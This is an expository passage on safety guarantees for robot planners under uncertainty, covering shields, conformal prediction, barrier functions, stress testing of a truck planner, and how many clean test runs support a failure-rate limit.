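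In the paper's worked example, the robot must stay at least 2 cells from a pedestrian. The network predicts that the pedestrian will be at (17.3, 9.7) after one step, with a radius of 0.74, and at (17.9, 9.7) after two steps, with a radius of 1.33. The robot can safely go east to (18, 5), which is 4.8 cells from the pedestrian's first predicted position. A move north from there would probably take it to (18, 7), only 2.7 cells from the second. The planner adds the 1.33 radius to the 2-cell minimum, so it requires 3.33 cells and blocks the move. Without the radius, it would allow the move.

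To find the permitted actions, the planner works backwards from the last predicted step, where it keeps every reachable belief support that contains no unsafe cell. For each earlier step, it keeps a support if no cell in it is unsafe and some action leads only to supports kept for the next step. The supports kept for each future step form a separate region, similar to the winning regions for fixed obstacles. The planner discards these regions once the pedestrians have moved. POMCP enforces the regions by on-the-fly backtracking, but only for the first three steps of every simulation.

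### An average over time

Sheng and colleagues prove that the robot keeps its distance for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the time, averaged over an infinitely long run. The proof uses only the one-step radius. Dixit and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover predictions further ahead, so the radii for two and three steps are reasonable estimates without a guarantee.

The guarantee is weak for a finite run. With Sheng and colleagues' learning rate of 0.0008 and $\delta_1 = \delta = 0.05$, the extra term in the bound is $63.5/T$. Over 100 steps, the theorem allows misses in up to 68.5% of them. It takes 6,350 steps to reduce the extra term to 0.01.

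The radius also adapts slowly. The planner uses the last 30 errors, and with the values in the worked example, the radius is the largest of them. It takes about 23 misses in a row to enlarge it further. At that point the formula calls for the 31st smallest error, and because there are only 30, the radius becomes infinite.

The tests used recorded pedestrian paths from three public datasets, with $\delta = 0.05$ and a required distance of half a cell. The table gives results for the largest crowd in each dataset, averaged over 100 runs.

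| Dataset and crowd size | Time at a safe distance, no shield | Shield without radii | Shield with radii | Travel time, no shield | Travel time, shield with radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 65 people | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 21.2 s | 22.6 s |
| Hotel, 55 people | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 20.2 s | 20.3 s |
| GC, 200 people | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 39.6 s | 74.3 s |

The shield with radii reached the 95% target in all nine combinations of dataset and crowd size. The shield without radii did so in four, and plain POMCP in none. Computation time rose from 0.28 to 0.35 seconds per step, which is acceptable for a slow robot.

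But these are shares of time, not of runs. In the crowd of 200, the robot's closest approach to anyone averaged 0.25 cells across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If these distances are in the same units as the required half-cell distance, the robot must have broken the limit at some point in at least 70% of runs. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of coming too close during a trip needs a different guarantee.

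The proof also assumes near-perfect beliefs and at least one permitted action at every step. Looking three steps ahead does not ensure that the robot will always have a permitted action. It can enter a narrow passage that is safe for three steps and then meet someone coming the other way, or a sudden jump in the radius can make every cell around the robot unsafe.

Dixit and colleagues encountered this problem in simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee. Their controller could solve its planning problem in only 81% to 84% of 1,000 simulations per setting, compared with about 97% for a method that assumes Gaussian errors. They attribute the lower rate to sudden changes in the size of the regions. When a solution existed, the drone avoided the frisbee at least 99.2% of the time and kept a much smaller margin than it did under an earlier, more cautious method.

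Sheng and colleagues also state that their policy has the highest return among those that meet the requirement, but their proof compares only actions that the shield permits. The requirement applies to an average over an infinite run, so it doesn't limit what happens before a given time. A robot could push through the crowd to its destination, keep clear of people forever afterwards, and still meet the requirement. The shield is stricter than the requirement, which is good for safety but can lower the return.

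### Keeping a continuous robot away from an edge

Robots that move continuously need a safety check many times per second, while gathering information can take many seconds of planning. Vahs and colleagues argue that a single tree search handles both badly, because short time steps limit how far ahead it can plan and long ones slow its reactions. Their March 2026 design uses separate controllers for reaching the goal, gathering information and staying safe.

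In their model, the state $x$ changes according to

$$dx = \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big)\,dt + \sigma(x)\,dW$$

where $u$ is the control, $f$ is the motion without control, $g$ is the effect of the control, and $dW$ is random noise. A function $h(x)$ is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The barrier function $B = 1/h$ therefore grows to infinity as the robot approaches the edge. The controller must always choose a $u$ for which the expected rate of change of $B$ is small:

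$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \frac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\sigma^\top \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial x^2}\,\sigma\right] \le \alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. $B$ may rise quickly far from the edge but may hardly rise at all on average close to it.

Take a robot on a line at distance $h$ from a cliff, moving away from it at speed $u$ with noise $\sigma = 0.3$, and let $\alpha(h) = h$. The condition becomes

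$$u \ge \frac{0.09}{h} - h^3$$

At a distance of 1, the robot may approach the cliff at a speed of up to 0.91. At 0.1 it must retreat at about 0.9, and at 0.01 it must retreat at 9.

Clark and Fan (2023) proved in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* that this condition keeps a robot with a known state safe with probability one. They also refuted the same claim for a popular weaker condition, which limits only how fast $h$ may fall on average. An uncontrolled particle that drifts at random satisfies the weaker condition but eventually crosses the edge of the safe set.

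The required speed has no upper limit, as *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes. A robot with a top speed of 1 can't meet the condition when it is within about 0.09 of the cliff. If noise carries it that close, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Protecting most of the particles

When the state is hidden, the safety controller uses a belief control barrier function, which applies the barrier condition to particles. All particles receive the same control, but each moves with its own noise. Between measurements, the controller records the lowest value of $h$ each particle has reached.

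If the particles are independent samples from the true belief, the robot's real path is one more draw from the same distribution, so conformal prediction applies, using particles instead of past errors. With $N$ particles and an allowed risk of $\bar\delta$ per interval, the controller has to keep the $p = \lceil (N+1)(1-\bar\delta) \rceil$ safest particles out of the unsafe region. For 8,000 particles and a risk of 0.01, it keeps 7,921 out and ignores the 79 that have come closest to the hazard or entered it.

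To choose the control, the controller solves

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{want}}\| \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition at each protected particle}$$

where $u_{\text{want}}$ is the control proposed by the other two controllers. The barrier condition is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve very quickly. The robot therefore does what it wanted to do, changed only as much as safety requires.

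Vahs and colleagues prove that if the program always has a solution during an interval, the robot stays safe throughout it with probability at least $1-\bar\delta$. Over $M$ intervals, the bound is $(1-\bar\delta)^M$. With five measurements per second and $\bar\delta = 0.01$, a ten-second run has 50 intervals, so the bound is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

To guarantee a 99% chance of safety over the same run, the risk per interval must be $1 - 0.99^{1/50}$, or about 0.0002, which requires at least 4,975 particles. The paper's formula uses the allowed risk where it should use the required safety probability. In this example, it would give 0.088 per interval, which is more than 400 times too high.

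The probability in this theorem is an average over the random draw of particles. With 100 particles and a limit of 0.01, the robot at the bridge may cross only if no particle has a cracked bridge. As calculated earlier, its risk averaged over draws is about 0.0027, which is within the limit, but whenever it crosses, its risk is 0.02.

The proof also has a gap because the bound doesn't account for the controller using the particles to choose $u$. The particles are then no longer a neutral sample, much as a model's error on its training data understates its error on new data. The effect is probably small with thousands of particles and a two-dimensional control.

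Extending the guarantee beyond one interval requires the further assumption that a measurement never turns an acceptably safe belief into an unsafe one. A measurement that indicates danger can do this, as when a "cracked" report raises the probability of a crack from 0.02 to 0.155. Vahs and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests, but it could easily happen when a robot with an ambiguous sensor is near a hazard, and the bound for the whole run would then fail.

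### Separate controllers against a single tree

The goal-reaching controller treats the average of the particles as the true position and drives towards the goal. The information-gathering controller changes this command so that, on average, each measurement brings the robot closer to knowing where it is. This second controller relies on a neural network trained by trial and error in simulation. The theory holds only if the network is perfectly trained, so in practice there is no proof that the robot will reach its goal.

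Vahs and colleagues compared the design with CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, the continuous planners that penalize violations. In their version of LightDark, the robot gets its best measurements right beside the forbidden zone. In Antenna, it measures only its distance from an antenna. The table gives results from 100 runs of each.

| Method | LightDark: reached goal | LightDark: stayed safe | LightDark: both | Antenna: both |
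|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPOMCPOW, 1 s steps | 72% | 69% | 40% | – |
| CPOMCPOW, 0.1 s steps | 52% | 86% | 47% | 0% |
| CPFT-DPW, 1 s steps | 90% | 35% | 35% | – |
| CPFT-DPW, 0.1 s steps | 66% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Goal and safety controllers | 51% | 100% | 51% | 5% |
| Goal and information controllers | 100% | 3% | 3% | 40% |
| All three controllers | 99% | 100% | 99% | 95% |

In the tree-search rows, shorter time steps made both planners safer but less likely to reach the goal, which supports the argument about time steps. The rows for two controllers show that neither information gathering nor the safety filter is enough on its own.

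The size of the lead is less informative because the tree-search planners had a different objective, with distance to the goal as reward and distance to the unsafe region as cost. They also used settings from their original paper and, unlike the information-gathering controller, were not trained in each environment.

Measured safety was much better than the guarantee. In a third task, the robot could find its position only by bumping into walls, and Vahs and colleagues had to allow a risk of 0.1 per interval because otherwise the robot would not move. Over 50 intervals, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, but in most settings the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs.

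The design also ran on a real platform that floats on air bearings and locates itself by colliding with walls. The safety controller updated 50 times per second with 8,000 particles, far faster than the tree-search planners with support-based shields described earlier.

The controllers can work against each other. In one simulation, the goal lay beyond the unsafe region, the safety controller blocked the direct route, and the robot stood still until time ran out. Vahs and colleagues added a rule that sends the robot towards new information after one second without progress. The rule freed the robot in that simulation, but they do not prove that it always will.

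### An automaton built from moments of certainty

Some tasks have no final goal. For example, a patrol robot may have to visit three places over and over without entering a hazard. An automaton, which has finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, can track which places the robot still has to visit. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs about a continuous position, so a program can't list them all and plan over the list.

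Problems in which observations sometimes reveal the state are easier to analyse, as described earlier. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *REBA*, look for approximate versions of these moments inside a tree search. Their planner, published in June 2026, counts a belief as revealed if it passes three tests:

- its particles are tightly clustered compared with other recent beliefs;
- the latest observation was informative;
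- uncertainty has dropped since the previous node.

The planner stores the average position of the particles as an anchor, keeping at most 100 anchors. It builds a small finite model by counting how often each action leads from one anchor to another. It then combines this model with the task automaton to compute a recommended action for each anchor and each stage of the patrol. The tree search gives the recommended action a bonus that shrinks to zero over time, and rollouts follow the recommendation when they reach a revealed belief.

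None of this blocks an action, so the robot will still take an unsafe one if the search finds that it has a higher average return. The finite model also checks for hazards only at the anchor, so a belief can count as safe even when some of its particles are inside an obstacle.

Chen and colleagues do prove a theorem, but it applies to a robot that follows the recommendations directly, not to one that uses them to guide a search. Let $\hat V$ be the probability of success in the finite model. The real probability is at least

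$$\hat V - \delta_{\text{learn}} - 2\sqrt{H\varepsilon_P} - 2\sqrt{H L\,\varepsilon_{\text{map}}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{learn}}$ is the probability that the anchors or the learned model fail the theorem's conditions, $H$ is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the outcome is settled, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the error in the learned transition probabilities. The last term depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{map}}$, the distance between a revealed position and its anchor, and on $L$, which describes how quickly the robot's transition probabilities change with position.

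The bound is too loose to use at the paper's settings. In the two-dimensional patrol, the motion noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes $L$ about 8, and a position may be 0.5 from its anchor. If this is ordinary distance, the last term is at least 4 even for $H = 1$. Subtracting it from a probability gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing. Chen and colleagues also estimate the error terms from measurements and get worst-case scores of 0.35 to 0.62 on their main tasks. Those scores can help a designer notice when the model is getting worse, but they are not proven limits.

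The method works well as guidance. With moving obstacles, the robot completed 11.2 patrols in 500 steps, compared with 7.6 for the best competing planner. In a three-dimensional navigation task, it reached the goal safely in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 15 of 20, though this difference could be due to chance. The finite model took up only 12% to 15% of the planning time.

If the sensor can't distinguish two mirrored positions, the tests reject every belief and the planner falls back on ordinary tree search. Errors in the finite model are more dangerous because they can make the planner much less safe than tree search without guidance. On a version of LightDark with repeated visits, the full planner succeeded in all 30 runs without a safety violation, and unguided tree search succeeded in 28. When Chen and colleagues replaced the learned transition probabilities with fixed ones, only 18 runs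 succeeded. When they removed the automaton's information about the task, only 10 succeeded, with an average of 1.43 safety violations per run.

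## Testing a claimed guarantee

Chen and colleagues' planner completed 30 runs of LightDark without a safety violation. On its own, that record is compatible with a failure probability of almost 10% per run. A reader judging such a claim has to know how much of its support comes from the runs and how much from the proof.

### What clean runs prove

If a planner fails in each run with probability $p$, it completes $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after $n$ clean runs:

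$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A planner that failed more often than this would show zero failures less than 5% of the time. The last column of the table is for a robot that always crosses the bridge without inspecting it, which carries a risk of 0.02.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure probability | Chance of a clean record for the robot that always crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
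| 70 | 4.2% | 24% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Sheng and colleagues tested their shields with 10 runs per problem, and Zhitnikov and Indelman used 70 in their first two tests of pruning. These are too few runs to confirm that the probability of failure is at most 1%, so that claim depends on the proof.

For more than about 30 runs, $3/n$ approximates the bound well. Drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" for side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm and for how long. The same questions apply to robot tests, since a simulator that checks for collisions once per second can miss a brief one, and a 50-step run can't reveal a failure at step 60.

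A test that allows no failures also rejects many good planners. A robot that inspects the bridge and crosses only on a "sound" report has a 0.2% risk of falling per run, a fifth of a 1% limit, but it has a 45% chance of falling at least once in 299 runs. If the tester decides beforehand to do 473 runs and accept one failure, passing is equally strong evidence, and this robot passes 76% of the time.

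Testing a limit that applies after every observation takes even more runs. Only 11.6% of inspections give a "cracked" report, so a tester needs about 2,600 runs to see 299 such reports.

The bound also holds only if nobody chose the planner based on its results in the same runs. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine thresholds for their shield and reported the one with the fewest failures in 200 runs, so the reported failure rate is probably a little lower than the true rate.

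Ordinary testing becomes impractical when accidents are rare. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) used New York's taxis as a benchmark, which had one critical crash per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, a tester would need about 400 million miles without a critical crash, a distance the whole taxi fleet takes about five months to drive.

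### Searching for failures

Testing in simulation costs less than testing on the road, but most simulated runs of a good planner end safely and reveal little. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks for a search that targets failures: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the total probability of failure.

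Importance sampling is a method for the last task. It makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a sequence of chance events $x$ in the original model and $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered one, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

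For the robot that inspects first, the tester could make half of the simulated bridges cracked and have the inspection miss half of the cracks. A quarter of the runs then end in a fall. Each fall counts as $(0.02/0.5) \times (0.1/0.5) = 0.008$, so the estimate averages $0.25 \times 0.008 = 0.002$, the correct risk. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the risk takes 300 runs, compared with about 50,000 in the original simulation.

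Choosing $q$ is the hard part, because the tester has to know roughly where the failures are. If the altered simulation leaves out some kind of failure, the estimate leaves it out too. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes a way to improve $q$ over several rounds, but warns that such methods give no guarantee because they may not cover every scenario. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a similar workflow of finding the likely failure region, concentrating the tests there and then certifying a failure probability.

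Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure by using reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors or gusts of wind. The adversary gains reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using improbable disturbances. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a notable early application was testing a prototype system for avoiding mid-air collisions.

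The probability of the most likely failure can be far below the total probability of failure. On the route with 100 bridges, the most likely failure is a fall at the first bridge, which happens in 0.2% of runs, but the robot falls somewhere along the route in 18% of runs.

An online planner's search is random, so the same disturbances can cause a crash in one run and not in the next. The tester therefore has to fix the planner's random seed or repeat each run several times.

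### A test of a commercial truck planner

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the highway simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and at every step the test adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors follow a normal distribution that widens with distance.

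The adversary's reward at each step is $\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the probability density of the error $a$. If a run ends without a collision, the adversary also loses 5,000 points plus 1,000 times the closest distance between the vehicles.

Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling. This method trains a generative model on sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains on those.

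Ordinary simulation of the commercial planner produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. After 1,000 training runs for each method, the adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the diffusion model did so in about 3%. A simple driver model often used in research crashed in 40% of ordinary simulations, so the commercial planner was a much harder target.

The 94.6% is the adversary's success rate, so it is weak evidence of how often the truck would crash. Under the assumed sensor errors, the 2,000 crash-free runs put the crash probability below 0.15% with 95% confidence. The adversary loses at least 5,000 points if it fails to cause a collision, so it scores higher by using extremely improbable errors to cause one. The total log-probability of its errors averaged −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion model, whose errors were about as likely as those in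 ordinary simulation. Warner and colleagues didn't reweight either set of collisions to estimate a failure probability.

The searches are more useful for finding faults. In four of the diffusion model's nine collisions, the truck physically could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues classify the other five as planner failures, which engineers can try to fix. The adversary found many more collisions, but most followed similar patterns.

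Warner and colleagues sized the errors to represent the worst sensor a specification would allow. They argue that a real sensor within the specification should be at least as safe. But their model adds up log-probabilities step by step, which treats successive errors as independent. A sensor that is always off in the same direction would be extremely improbable in this model, even if each error was within the specification. They also didn't compare the simulation with real driving.

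### Checking the proof

Tests alone can rarely establish a strict limit, so the details of the proof matter. It helps to start with the event whose probability the theorem bounds. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ensures that at least one sequence of $h$ actions from the current state keeps the chance of a violation below a threshold. The agent might not take those actions and, like the δ-shield, this shield ignores past risk, so a threshold of 1% doesn't limit the whole run's risk to 1%.

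Over 20 steps of the runway task TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal's strictest threshold gives the 36% lower bound on the chance of avoiding failure mentioned earlier. In tests with the least favourable sensor behaviour they could find within their model, 73% of runs avoided failure. At a looser threshold of 0.85 per step, the bound was 4% and the measured share was 65%. These results are consistent with the theorem, but its bounds are far too weak to certify an aircraft.

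The reader should then check whether the proof assumes exact beliefs while the program uses particles or other samples. Scarbro and Mangal compared the shield described earlier, which has a proof, with a version that needs less computation but tracks 500 sampled beliefs and has no proof. In the same TaxiNet tests, the proven version failed in 27% of runs and the sampled version in 34.5%. But the proven version was too slow for two of the four test problems, the larger of which had only 344 states.

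A proof may also cover only the plan in the search tree, which the robot can abandon when it searches again. On the bridge, a planner could correctly prove a risk of 0.002 for a plan to inspect first and cross only if the report is "sound". If the robot received a "cracked" report and searched again for the plan with the highest return, it would cross anyway, and its actual risk would be 0.02.

Tests should also cover what happens when the method blocks every action. Scarbro and Mangal count these runs separately, as "stuck". On Obstacle with typical sensor behaviour, their proven shield failed in 6% of runs and got stuck in 80%, so only 14% succeeded. Counting stuck runs as safe would raise that figure to 94%. In a separate TaxiNet comparison, a shield based on conformal prediction failed in only 15.5% of runs, compared with 39% for the proven shield, but it got stuck in 84%. Where stopping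 isn't safe, the safety claim has to include the risk of the fallback that takes over.

### How wrong the model may be

The last check is how much error in the model the guarantee can tolerate. Suppose the bridge's probabilities come from data: a survey found 4 cracked bridges out of 200, and the inspection missed 5 cracks out of 50 in trials. The best estimates are 0.02 and 0.1, which give the usual risk of 0.002 for inspecting first. But the true values could be higher. A Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, has an upper end of 0.050 for the first and 0.218 for the second. Each of these is too low with probability at most 2.5%, so with 95% confidence, the risk is at most

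$$0.0504 \times 0.218 = 0.011$$

This is more than five times the estimate and slightly above a limit of 0.01, so the data don't show that the robot meets it, even if the proof is correct.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build such intervals into a shield for agents that can see their state. The agent has a risk budget $y$ and must assign a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state $s'$. For a definite choice of action and budgets, the shield requires

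$$\max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,v(s') \le y$$

where the maximum is over all transition probabilities $P$ within the intervals.

In Heck and colleagues' coin toss, where the limit is 0.5, the agent could assign a risk budget of 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2. This avoids their impossibility result because the agent divides the risk before the coin lands, so the shield doesn't need to infer what the agent would have done in the other room. If the probability of room 1 is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case risk of this division is 0.6, so the shield rejects it. The agent can then assign at most 5/6 to room 1.

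With 95% confidence, every policy this shield allows meets the risk limit. In the experiments, the interval-based shields met the required safety level, while shields built from best estimates frequently missed it when there was little data. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so here too the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments.

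Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also point out that no number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. This matters for support-based shields like those of Carr and colleagues, which need a complete list of possible transitions to guarantee that the agent reaches its goal. A designer can assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, but that assumption has to come from knowledge of the system. If the minimum is 0.01, the chance of missing a particular transition in 299 samples is just under 5%.

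When the state is hidden, errors in the sensor model matter too. Scarbro and Mangal compared their proven shield, which allows for a range of sensor error rates, with one that uses only the best estimates. They searched within the range for the error rates that caused the most failures. On TaxiNet, the proven shield failed in 27.0% of runs and got stuck in 34.5%. The best-estimate shield failed in 37.5% and got stuck in 14.0%, so it completed more runs despite failing more often. Neither result covers conditions that push the error rates outside the range, such as a dirty camera.

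*Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly a policy can do outside the range of probabilities it was built for. The task was to avoid another aircraft whose probability of accelerating in a particular direction was uncertain. A policy built for probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 guaranteed only a 0.55 probability of completing the flight safely when the range was widened to between 0.2 and 0.8. A policy built for the wider range guaranteed at least 0.76.

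In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the observation probabilities can change before a finished policy's value falls by a given amount. Allowing larger changes never improves the worst-case value, so a program can find the threshold by bisection. A change of 0.015 was enough to cut the value by 25% on Tiger, compared with 0.71 on a small RockSample map.

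Policies that perform equally well can differ in how much model error they tolerate. In a factory example, Kraske and colleagues compared a policy designed for a 99% accurate inspection machine with one designed for a machine about 90% accurate. Both let through about 1% of faulty parts, but the second tolerated much larger errors in the machine's stated accuracy.

Kraske and colleagues' method needs a policy with a fixed, finite memory, which planners like POMCP don't produce. A tester can still run such a planner with its usual model and simulate the real world separately, using different error rates. Each set of error rates needs its own runs, and it still takes a few hundred runs without a failure to support a 1% limit on the probability of failure.
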